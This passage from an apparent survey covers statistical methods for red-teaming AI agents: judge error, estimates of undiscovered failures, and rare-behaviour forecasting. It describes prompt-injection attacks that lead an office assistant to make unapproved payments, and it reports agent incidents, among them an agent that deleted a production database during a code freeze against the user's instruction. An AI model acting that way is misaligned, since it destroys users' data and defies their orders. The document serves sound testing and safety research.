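Specificity matters just as much when violations are rare. If specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the true rate would be 5.2%, and at 0.95 it would be zero, because false alarms would account for every flag. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes all these uncertainties. For 1,000 runs, 50 confirmed violations and 200 confirmed safe runs, 198 of which the judge passes, the interval is 2.7% to 10.4%. A team that treated the 5% as the true rate would have reported an interval of 3.8% to 6.5%.

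The correction doesn't help when the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the sensitivity, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But a clean result is less reassuring when the judge is weak. In Stoelinga and Timmer's formula, f becomes the chance that the failure occurs and the judge flags it. In the earlier example with f = 10%, thirty clean runs reduced the chance of a fault from 20% to about 1%. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.60, they reduce it only to about 4%.

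### When the judge's error rate changes

The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the test runs as on the runs used to measure its accuracy. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, and recognising success is different from recognising a violation. Still, a red team that measures its judge on short, obvious violations could greatly overestimate the judge's sensitivity to long, subtle ones.

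Ameur and colleagues recommend that people review a random sample of the actual test runs. In a simple version, reviewers check all 50 flagged runs and a random 95 of the 950 unflagged ones. Suppose they confirm 41 of the flagged runs and find three violations among the 95. Each of the three represents ten unflagged runs, so the estimate is 41 + 30 = 71 violations, or 7.1% of the 1,000 runs. The team doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity, and it doesn't matter if the judge does worse on long trajectories.

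This estimate is uncertain too. Three violations in 95 runs are compatible with a violation rate of about 1% to 9% among the unflagged runs, and so 5% to 13% overall. The method also relies on reviewers, who miss violations too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and eight conversations were on both lists. They disagreed about another eight, and in seven of those the defect was real and one of them had missed it.

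## Estimating the failures not yet found

When two people reviewed the ordering agent's conversations, each missed defects that the other caught, and there may be others that neither caught. A red team likewise knows how many failures its suite has found but not how many remain. Coverage and mutation scores compare a suite with a list that somebody wrote in advance. Statistical estimates of the remaining failures need only a record of what each run found.

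### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct kinds of failure found against the number of runs. Suppose a red team runs 500 randomly generated probes on the office assistant.

| Runs | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure found | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

If the last 100 runs found nothing new, there may be few failures left, or the generator may have stopped producing new kinds of attack. A generator that writes only invoice emails will eventually find every failure that such emails can cause, but none that require an uploaded document. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. One way to check is to change the attacking model or the place where the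 hostile text enters, and see whether new failures appear.

A plateau can be misleading even if the generator stays the same. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library for a week and counted the distinct paths it found through the code. Just before the six-hour mark, the count seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. It then surged and had reached 5,392 by the end of the week.

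The time since the last discovery is no better a guide. Twelve hours into the test, AFL's latest new path was 18 minutes old. At 24 hours, its latest was only 31 seconds old, although Böhme estimated that new paths had become about nine times rarer.

### No failures in 300 runs

If an agent failed in 0.99% of runs, the chance that 300 independent runs would all end safely is 0.9901³⁰⁰, or 5%. A team that sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit. Unlike Stoelinga and Timmer's formula, this limit doesn't require a guess about the agent before testing.

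Böhme also discusses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next run fails after n clean runs at 1/(n + 2), or about 0.3% here. This is a best guess rather than an upper limit, and it assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before testing.

With a limit of 1%, an assistant that handles 200 invoices a week could still pay two of them wrongly every week. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The four red-teaming services in GreyZone, from the first section, averaged 68 to 133 seconds per run, so 3,000 runs done one at a time would take two to five days. If the oracle is a judging model that flags only 60% of violations, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

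The runs must also be independent draws from the generator. Suppose 5% of the generator's emails always fool the office assistant, and the team runs ten emails 30 times each. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten is one of these, and repeating them doesn't change that. The team would then see no failures in 300 runs and report a failure rate below 1% when the true rate is 5%. With 300 different emails, it would almost certainly have seen a failure.

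### Failures seen only once

Once a suite has found some failures, the kinds it has seen only once indicate how fast new ones are still appearing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the estimator while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If f₁ kinds appeared exactly once in n runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about

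U = f₁ / n.

Suppose that five of the office assistant's 12 kinds of failure appeared exactly once in the 500 runs. The estimated chance that another run would reveal a new kind is then 5/500, or 1%, because five of the 500 runs showed a kind of failure that none of the other 499 did. At that rate, there is a 37% chance of finding nothing new in 100 runs, so the flat end of the discovery curve was weak evidence that the team had finished.

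Anne Chao, a statistician, developed an estimator of the total number of kinds that also uses f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

total ≈ kinds found + f₁² / (2f₂).

If two of the 12 kinds appeared twice, the estimated total is 12 + 25/4, or about 18. Another of Böhme's formulas predicts that the next 500 runs would find about three of the missing six. Ecologists, who use these formulas to count species, usually extrapolate no further than twice the original sample. Böhme recommends treating the estimate as a lower limit, because some kinds may be concentrated where the search rarely goes. He compares these kinds to species that live only in Madagascar, which a survey of rainforests could easily miss.

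*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same idea to mutants, estimating how many a test generator could eventually kill. If a red team's generator has already killed nearly that many, running it longer will kill few more, and the team would need a different generator to kill the rest.

Both estimates depend on how the team groups its failures. U is close to the attack success rate if the team groups them by exact wording, and close to zero if it groups together all the failures that one very broad repair would fix.

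The simple formula can also be wrong when one run shows several new things. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a rarely visited section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. The paper's correction instead counts the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, the correction reduced the median error to a fifth. For the office assistant, if three of the five rare failures happened in the same run, the estimate would fall from 1% to 0.6%.

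A clean suite has no failures to count, so Böhme counts behaviours. In the image-library test, each species was a combination of a path and whether the program crashed. A first crash would be a new combination, so the chance of a new combination is an upper limit on the chance of a first crash. After 24 hours, 95 paths had occurred exactly once in AFL's 124.8 million inputs, which gives a limit of about 8 in 10 million.

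A red team could apply this estimate to sequences of tool calls, though the result may be too low. Suppose 300 clean runs of the office assistant all follow one of four sequences, and each sequence appears many times. The estimate is zero because no sequence appears only once. But an unsafe payment can follow the same sequence as a safe one, and the plain limit from 300 clean runs is still 1%, so the team should report 1%.

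### Searches that learn from their results

These formulas assume that the chance of finding each kind of failure stays the same throughout testing. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps every input that reaches a new path and tries variations on it, which makes nearby paths easier to find. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and observe that the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search continues. An estimate based on the whole search can therefore be too low, because it includes many early runs, when errors were harder to find.

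In the image-library test, extrapolation from the first ten minutes predicted that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but it covered 83.3%. Böhme found that this bias faded as discoveries became rarer. It may not fade in the same way for a language model that rewrites its attacks, since the model could try an entirely new technique at any point.

The bias can also make an estimate too high. Böhme excludes tools that deliberately take a new path with every input, because they see everything they find only once. ASPIRE's exploring component, which looks for consequences that have not yet occurred, does this to some extent, so applying the Good-Turing formula to its results would exaggerate how many failures remain.

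*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming system that spends more of its budget on risks where it has already found failures. Zhang, Lv and colleagues warn that the system's reported failure rates don't estimate how often failures happen in deployment. A team that wants both discoveries and estimates could search adaptively first, then stop the generator from learning, draw a new random set of probes from it, and base the estimates on those probes alone.

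### Two independent teams

Another method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For red teams, the marked animals are the failures that one team found. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ failures, with m in common, Chapman's version of the estimate is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

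Suppose one team finds 10 failures in the office assistant and another finds 8, with 4 in common. Together they have found 14. The second team found 40% of the first team's failures, so its 8 are probably about 40% of the total, which would make the total 20. Chapman's formula corrects for small numbers and gives 11 × 9 / 5 − 1 = 18.8, so about five failures remain unfound. The standard error is about 4, so the total could plausibly be from 14 to 27.

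The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy for a given team to find. Suppose there are 30 failures. Ten are easy, and each team finds nine of them on average. The other 20 are hard, and each team finds two of them on average. The teams then have 11 failures each, with about eight in common. Together they have found 14, and the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 9 − 1 = 15. Because the teams find mostly the same easy failures, the list looks almost complete when more than half of the failures are missing from it.

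Similar teams cause a similar error. If the team that found 8 failures had started from the other team's list of attacks, the overlap might have been 7 instead of 4. The estimate would then be about 11, which is the number of different failures the two teams would have found. Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. With only 1 failure in common, the estimate would be 48.5.

### Four services against 46 scenarios

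In GreyZone, Zhou and colleagues ran each service three times on each of 46 scenarios covering ten independently developed applications, for a total of 552 valid runs.

| Service | Successful runs out of 138 | Success rate | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 |

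Together, the four services broke 18 scenarios. All four broke 12 of these, two services broke another two, and only one service broke each of the remaining four.

PyRIT and Dreadnode broke 13 of the same scenarios, so Chapman's formula gives 16 × 16 / 14 − 1, or about 17 breakable scenarios. That is fewer than the 18 that the four services together broke. The other five pairs of services give estimates from 14 to 17.5, so a company that hired any two of these services and applied the formula would have underestimated the total.

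Both causes of underestimation are present here. Seven scenarios broke in all 12 runs and four broke in only one, so they differed greatly in difficulty. The services were also alike in that they all used GPT models to write their attacks. Chao's formula does a little better when it counts services instead of runs. Four scenarios were broken by only one service and two were broken by two, which gives an estimate of 18 + 16/4 = 22.

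The other 28 scenarios may be robust, or nobody may have attacked them well enough. Some applications have safeguards, such as permission checks, that could stop an attack however it is worded. No service broke any of the 14 scenarios in the banking, smart-home and cluster-management applications, so those applications may be better protected.

But the services' attacks involved little effort. In 22 of the 28 scenarios, the hostile text sits in something the agent reads later, such as a product review or a web page. The rules allowed one such text per run, so a service couldn't revise it after a failure. Runs against the cluster-management agent took the services only 3 to 15 seconds on average.

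Even without these restrictions, 12 runs per scenario are too few to establish robustness. If we treat the runs as independent, 12 clean runs show only that the success rate is probably below 22%. A scenario that breaks in one run out of 12 on average has a 35% chance of surviving all 12. Four scenarios broke only once, which suggests that such scenarios exist, and some of the 28 could easily be among them.

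### Forecasting rare behaviour

Counting failures uses little of the information in each probe. A prompt that would succeed in 2% of attempts and one that could never succeed will usually look the same after a single run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate the probability p that each prompt will produce the harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score,

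ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They then fit a straight line to the relationship between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line forecasts the most dangerous prompt in a much larger deployment.

Suppose the line gives p = 0.1% for the worst of 100 prompts and 1% for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

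Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions.

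*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability that a model gives any harmful answer. This matters because a model may give harmful answers only very rarely. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 313 harmful questions once each, choosing the most likely word at every step, and 1.6% of its answers were harmful. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

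To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers adjust the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the adjusted one. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer answers but requires access to the model's weights.

They then tested forecasts on 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions, using a random 30% to forecast the worst risk among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because each question had 25 rewordings, so almost every question had versions in both groups.

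Jones and colleagues' method did worse on a harder test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

This can happen when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate this with a model that must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. When they drew the test set from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. A red team whose attacks are weaker than those of real attackers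 faces much the same problem.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings. They acknowledge that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, and they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

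Small samples are another source of error. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer for a model and a slightly altered copy of it. With 2,000 prompts, the two estimates differed by 0.28, which looked substantial, and a standard test found nothing wrong with the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Jones and colleagues assume the shape of this decline instead of estimating it, which takes less data, but a line fitted to ten points still depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test set.

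None of these language-model tests involved agents using tools. For an agent, estimating p means running the whole task many times, so 1,000 probes with 100 runs each would take 100,000 runs. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing computation by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

### Attackers choose their own probes

Every estimate in this section applies only to the distribution the probes came from. Böhme's claims cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and warn that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

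Suppose one in 10,000 emails from the red team's generator would get the office assistant to make an unapproved payment in 30% of runs. That email adds only 0.003 percentage points to the failure rate, and a test of 300 emails has a 97% chance of missing it. The estimates could be correct and the assistant still easy to exploit, because an attacker who discovers the email can send it every day.

The estimates are easier to defend for accidents. Nobody chooses when `pay_invoice` times out, so a team can draw realistic tasks and tool faults from the assistant's logs and estimate how often it pays an invoice twice. Jones and colleagues likewise suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release. Such a sample goes out of date when users start giving the assistant new kinds of work.

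## Whether adequacy scores predict real faults in ordinary software

Teams care about coverage and mutation scores because they expect a suite with a higher score to find more real faults, so that fewer remain after release. Researchers have tested this expectation mainly on ordinary software, whose developers keep records of the faults they fix.

A suite with a high adequacy score may find more of the faults that researchers already know about without reducing the number of failures users report after release, because the remaining faults may be of other kinds. Far more studies have tested whether scores predict the detection of known faults than whether they predict failures after release.

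### Planted faults and real faults

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, examined whether test suites detect mutants about as often as real faults. For each of eight programs, they drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests and ran them on mutants and on faulty versions. Only Space, a European Space Agency program, had real faults, 38 in all. On average, the suites detected 75% of its mutants and 77% of its faults.

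In the other seven programs, people planted the faults by hand. The suites detected these faults less often than they detected mutants, by 22 percentage points on average. The people who chose the faults had discarded any that many tests could detect, which probably explains the gap.

The matching averages for Space suggest that mutants are about as hard to detect as real faults. They don't show that a suite which kills more mutants than another also finds more faults, which is what a team needs to know. Namin and Kakarla repeated the study in 2011 with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two detection rates on Space, according to Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*

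Just and colleagues used many more real faults, 357 from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of suites that differed by one test, which the developers had written or strengthened to expose the fault. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, that test should also kill at least one extra mutant. It did for 73% of the faults. The test raised the mutation score in 75% of the 480 pairs and statement coverage in only 46%.

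Better mutation operators might have helped with about 10% of the faults, such as those where a developer had left out a `return` statement. For the remaining 17%, the researchers found no suitable operator. Most of these faults were wrong algorithms that developers had to modify or rewrite. Another was in code that checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and testing whether the product was zero. A product too large for the computer to store can come out as zero even when neither number is.

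Even a real fault that has matching mutants has few of them. Tests that exposed a fault without adding coverage killed two more mutants on average. The study had roughly 640 mutants per fault, so two more kills would typically raise the score by about 0.3 percentage points. A surviving mutant can therefore point to a missing test, but a small difference between two suites' scores is weak evidence of which finds more real faults.

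Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 suites automatically. Mutation scores usually correlated moderately or strongly with real fault detection, and in four of the five programs they did so significantly more strongly than statement coverage. But the analysis didn't control for the number of tests, which varied between suites.

### Why the number of tests matters

A larger suite tends to cover more code and find more faults because it has more tests. This can create a correlation between coverage and fault detection even if coverage itself makes no difference.

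| Suite size | Coverage | Suites | Suites that find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tests | Low | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| 10 tests | High | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 50 tests | Low | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| 50 tests | High | 80 | 56 (70%) |

Among suites of the same size, coverage makes no difference to whether a suite finds the fault. But across all sizes, 60% of the high-coverage suites find it, compared with 30% of the low-coverage ones, because most of the high-coverage suites are large.

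In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) compared coverage with effectiveness in five large Java programs. They drew 1,000 random suites of each of several sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests, for a total of 31,000. They measured effectiveness as the share of mutants (planted faults) that a suite killed, and included no real faults.

They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of suite pairs that coverage and effectiveness rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across suites of all sizes, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95, so the suite with more coverage also killed more mutants in at least about nine out of ten pairs. Among suites of the same size, τ fell to nearly zero for one program, Joda Time, but was between 0.46 and 0.85 for another, Apache POI. The paper's title is therefore a fair summary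 for some programs but too strong for others.

Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage. All three kinds in the study ranked suites in nearly the same order, so reporting several of them would add little information.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) tested how test suite size affects the correlation between mutation score and fault detection, using 299 real faults in Java and C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 suites of random sizes, then 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when size varied, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed. They concluded that the strong correlations in earlier work came mostly from differences in suite size.

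The same study contains evidence in favour of mutation scores. At each suite size, the researchers compared the top-scoring 10% of suites with randomly selected ones. The top-scoring suites found the fault more often, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. These averages seem to exclude the 93 of 231 Java faults and nine of 68 C faults for which the improvement was not statistically significant, so the typical benefit is smaller.

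Papadakis and colleagues suggest that irrelevant mutants weaken the correlation. Half of the faults had at least one mutant that was detected by nearly the same suites as the fault itself, but only about 1% of all mutants even moderately resembled the fault. The score counts all mutants equally, so the few relevant ones have little influence on it.

### The case against holding size constant

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a different group from the SafeAudit researchers, argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that controlling for size in this way is misleading. Their co-authors include Just and Holmes, who had treated size differently in their 2014 papers.

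One of their objections is statistical. A suite either finds a particular fault or doesn't, and a yes-or-no result can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share p of suites find the fault, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. This limit is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

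Fixing the size can make the split very uneven. For one of the Java faults, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool expose it. The table gives the paper's observed correlations, along with the chance of finding the fault and the highest possible correlation, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Suite size, as a share of the pool | Suites that find the fault | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
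|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Nearly every larger suite finds this fault, which leaves little for the mutation score to predict. The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters but stays between 55% and 60% of the maximum, so the drop doesn't show that mutation scores become less informative in larger suites. Chen and colleagues warn against using the maximum as an exact correction, because it depends on how the scores are distributed.

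For another fault in the same analysis, which only one test in its pool exposes, the correlation instead rises from 0.39 when size varies to between 0.57 and 0.70 at the fixed sizes. If size fully explained the correlation, holding size constant should weaken it for every fault.

Their other main objection is that test suites usually grow because developers notice that something is untested and write a test for it, rather than aiming for a set number. If a team went from 10 tests to 50 by filling gaps in coverage, a comparison restricted to suites of equal size would miss the benefit of having looked for gaps.

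Any 40 extra tests might have worked as well. To check, Chen and colleagues built suites for 231 real faults one test at a time, adding a test only if it covered something new or killed another mutant. Suites built either way did better than the same number of randomly chosen tests. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants until there was nothing left to cover, and mutants continued to help after that. Using coverage first and then mutants worked best.

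This result is more useful to a team than the disputed correlations, because it shows how to get more out of a given number of tests. Suite size also matters less if the aim is only to predict which suite has found more faults. In the invented example above, a high-coverage suite is twice as likely to have found the fault, even though its coverage isn't the reason. This prediction works only if teams reach high coverage by writing many tests. A team under pressure to reach a coverage target could write a few broad tests instead, and high coverage would then no longer predict that a suite has found more faults.

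Papadakis and colleagues, like Just and colleagues, scored suites on the corrected programs, but a team has only the faulty one. Chekam and colleagues scored suites on the faulty programs instead, in a 2017 study of C programs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that they found a benefit from strong mutation, in which a test kills a mutant only if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. But the benefit appeared mainly at high scores, so raising a low score slightly may achieve little.

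### Faults found after release

Some studies examine whether test coverage predicts defects found after release. According to *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?* (Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues, 2016), Mockus and colleagues found in 2009 that higher coverage led to fewer defects after release but took more testing effort. *Code Coverage and Postrelease Defects* (Kochhar and colleagues, 2017) examined 100 large open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between coverage and later bugs, either for whole projects or for individual files.

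Comparisons between projects are hard to interpret because a popular project may have both more tests than an obscure one and more users to report its bugs. The extra reports could hide a benefit from testing.

Ahmed and colleagues compared parts of programs instead. They started with 1,800 randomly selected Java projects and kept the 49 that they could build and analyse and that passed their own tests. They measured coverage and mutation score for each statement, block, method and class as of 1 December 2014. They then counted later bug fixes to each part, stopping when developers changed it for any other reason, because the old tests might no longer apply. A large suite may find more faults overall, but its size alone can't explain why the lines it runs would need fewer fixes than the lines it doesn't.

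The correlations were in the expected direction but very weak, ranging from −0.11 to −0.16 for statements, blocks and methods, so neither score explained more than 3% of the variation in later fixes. The difference between code with some coverage and code with none was much clearer.

| Part of the program | Average later fixes, covered | Average later fixes, not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.68 | 1.20 |
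| Block | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Method | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Class | 0.45 | 0.32 |

For units larger than a statement, these figures are fixes per line. The difference for classes is not statistically significant, partly because few classes had no coverage. A class also counts as covered if the tests run even one statement in it.

The weak correlations are compatible with the twofold difference because the number of fixes varies greatly within each group. Untested methods need about twice as many fixes on average, but coverage doesn't show which ones will need them. Similarly, parts with mutation scores of at least 75% needed about half as many fixes as the rest.

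The true correlations may be somewhat stronger than these. A program classified the code changes as bug fixes or other changes, and in a check it identified only 43% of the real fixes. Of the changes it labelled as fixes, 37% were something else. Such errors, if random, usually weaken a correlation. Developers may also test and repair important code more, which would hide some of the benefit of testing.

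Developers at Google see surviving mutants when they review code changes. *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?* (Petrović et al., 2021) examined serious faults that developers there had already fixed. For most of them, a mutant in the affected code could have revealed that a test was missing. This is encouraging because the faults had mattered in practice. But a developer would still have had to notice the mutant and write the right test, so the study doesn't show how many faults mutation testing would have prevented.

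### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, a plausible measure for testing neural networks, didn't work well. It is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates, and researchers proposed it in 2017 as an equivalent of code coverage.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to suites that found fewer defects, favoured certain predictions and contained inputs that were less natural.

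One weakness of the analogy with code is that individual neurons seldom have a separate role, as statements do. A test can't expose a fault in a statement that never runs, so an uncovered statement is a definite gap in the tests. But a network can give a wrong answer through a new combination of neurons, even if earlier tests activated each of those neurons.

More recent work, such as the 2025 study of 86 real bugs mentioned in the section on mutation, has directly compared planted faults in neural networks with real ones. A measure for agents also needs to be checked against real faults, however natural it seems, because coverage of tools or attack techniques could turn out to be more like statement coverage or neuron coverage.

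### Which premises hold for agents

The results for ordinary software depend on tests that give the same result on every run. Just and colleagues removed generated tests whose results changed between runs. A fault in an agent may cause a failure in only some of the runs that reach it, so a suite that repeats each probe is more likely to expose the fault than one that doesn't, even if both have full coverage. Coverage should therefore predict fault detection less well for agents than for ordinary programs, unless the report also gives the number of runs. Tests of the code around the model, such as a permission check, do give the same result each time, so the evidence on mutants applies best there.

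These studies also needed a set of known faults. Each of the 357 Java faults came with a faulty version, a corrected version and a test that told them apart. Researchers could build a similar set for agents from mistakes in permissions, tool code and instructions. Including faults in the model itself would be much harder, because retraining a model to remove one behaviour may change many others. These faults may resemble the Java faults that came from using a wrong algorithm, which no simple mutant could imitate.

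Ahmed and colleagues' result concerns bugs in ordinary use, where most people aren't trying to break the program. Suppose better tests remove five of an office assistant's ten faults. If each fault causes the same number of accidents, accidents fall by half. But if an attacker has a 30% chance of discovering each fault, the chance of finding at least one falls only from 97% to 83%. An attacker who knows which parts a suite has missed could improve those odds by starting there.

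Suite size is even harder to compare for agents than for ordinary software. One probe may be a fixed email and another an AutoPI search with up to 529 attempts. Chen and colleagues recommend directly measuring the resources needed to run or generate tests instead of counting the tests. For agents, the measure could be the number of model calls or the money spent.

A team could adapt Chen and colleagues' experiment to test whether an adequacy measure is worth using. The team would collect agent failures that people had found without the measure, then spend equal budgets on probes chosen by the measure and probes chosen at random. If the measure's probes didn't expose more of those failures than the random ones, the measure would be of little use for choosing probes. Lin and colleagues' comparison on an office agent came close to this, but it counted 76 leaks that they had already found with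 their own graph.

Until someone runs such tests, the difference between code with some coverage and code with none is the finding most likely to carry over to agents. A tool or permission that no probe has exercised therefore deserves attention before anyone tries to raise a score from 85% to 90%.

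## Whether probe suites anticipate agent failures after deployment

Researchers can check adequacy scores for ordinary software tests against decades of repair records. The public record of agent failures covers only a few years, but that is long enough to check whether probe suites test for the kinds of failure that later occur. There is less evidence on whether suites rank agents consistently, and very little on whether their results predict how often agents fail after deployment.

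### Incidents without an attacker

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company reports and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. The registry separates harm to a real party from demonstrations that harm was possible. For example, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, which counts as real harm. EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

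| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues then checked which of these events testers could have anticipated with InjecAgent, a fixed benchmark. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools a user might call with each of 62 attacks, and each case plants an attacker's instruction in a tool's reply. The cases correspond to three of the registry's twelve surfaces, or kinds of system: enterprise assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). None involves a multi-agent system, a memory store, an installed skill or a failure without an attacker.

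InjecAgent was designed to test injection, so it is unsurprising that it includes no accidents. The figure of three surfaces depends on a loose mapping from tools to products, since all the cases run on one generic framework. The registry's subtotals imply that 44 of the 92 failures without an adversary involved physical systems that don't use generative AI. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, 34 of the 81 records of real harm (42%) had no adversary.

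Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found a much larger share. They collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026, compared them with the most detailed sources available, and kept 199 in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Of these, 72 involved harm in the wild. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. Researchers had demonstrated another 89 attacks on released products, 76 of them prompt injections.

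Among the 72 harmful incidents, the most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a production system instead of a test system (23), and taking a drastic action without a check that a human process would require (21). Data loss was the most common harm (32).

The two collections probably differ partly because they include different kinds of incidents. Wang and colleagues left out incidents with a malicious owner and counted attack campaigns described in threat reports separately. The share of harm without an attacker could therefore be from about 40% to 85%, depending on the definition. On either count, a suite that tests only planted instructions leaves out much of the reported harm.

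### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

People who report an incident usually name a cause, but the agent might have done the same harm without it. Wang and colleagues' system, ROGUE-AI, tests the named cause by building two offline versions of each incident that differ only in that cause.

In the Replit case, the agent deleted the database during a code freeze, after the user had told it not to change anything without permission. According to the report, the loss happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

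| | Incident version | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a broken search in a demonstration app | The same |
| Standing rule | A code freeze is in force | The same |
| Database the tests use | The production database | A temporary one |
| Effect of running the tests | 1,206 production records disappear | The records stay |

Running the tests is a natural way to check a repair, so the agent meets the hazard in the ordinary course of its work. A script inspects the database afterwards and decides whether harm occurred. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

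τ = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

Before testing any models, the researchers run a scripted reckless agent, which must cause harm in the incident version and none in the control. In this replication, five current models wiped the records in about half of their incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. As in mutation analysis, the two versions differ in only one respect, here the shared database, so the database rather than the task alone explains the deletions.

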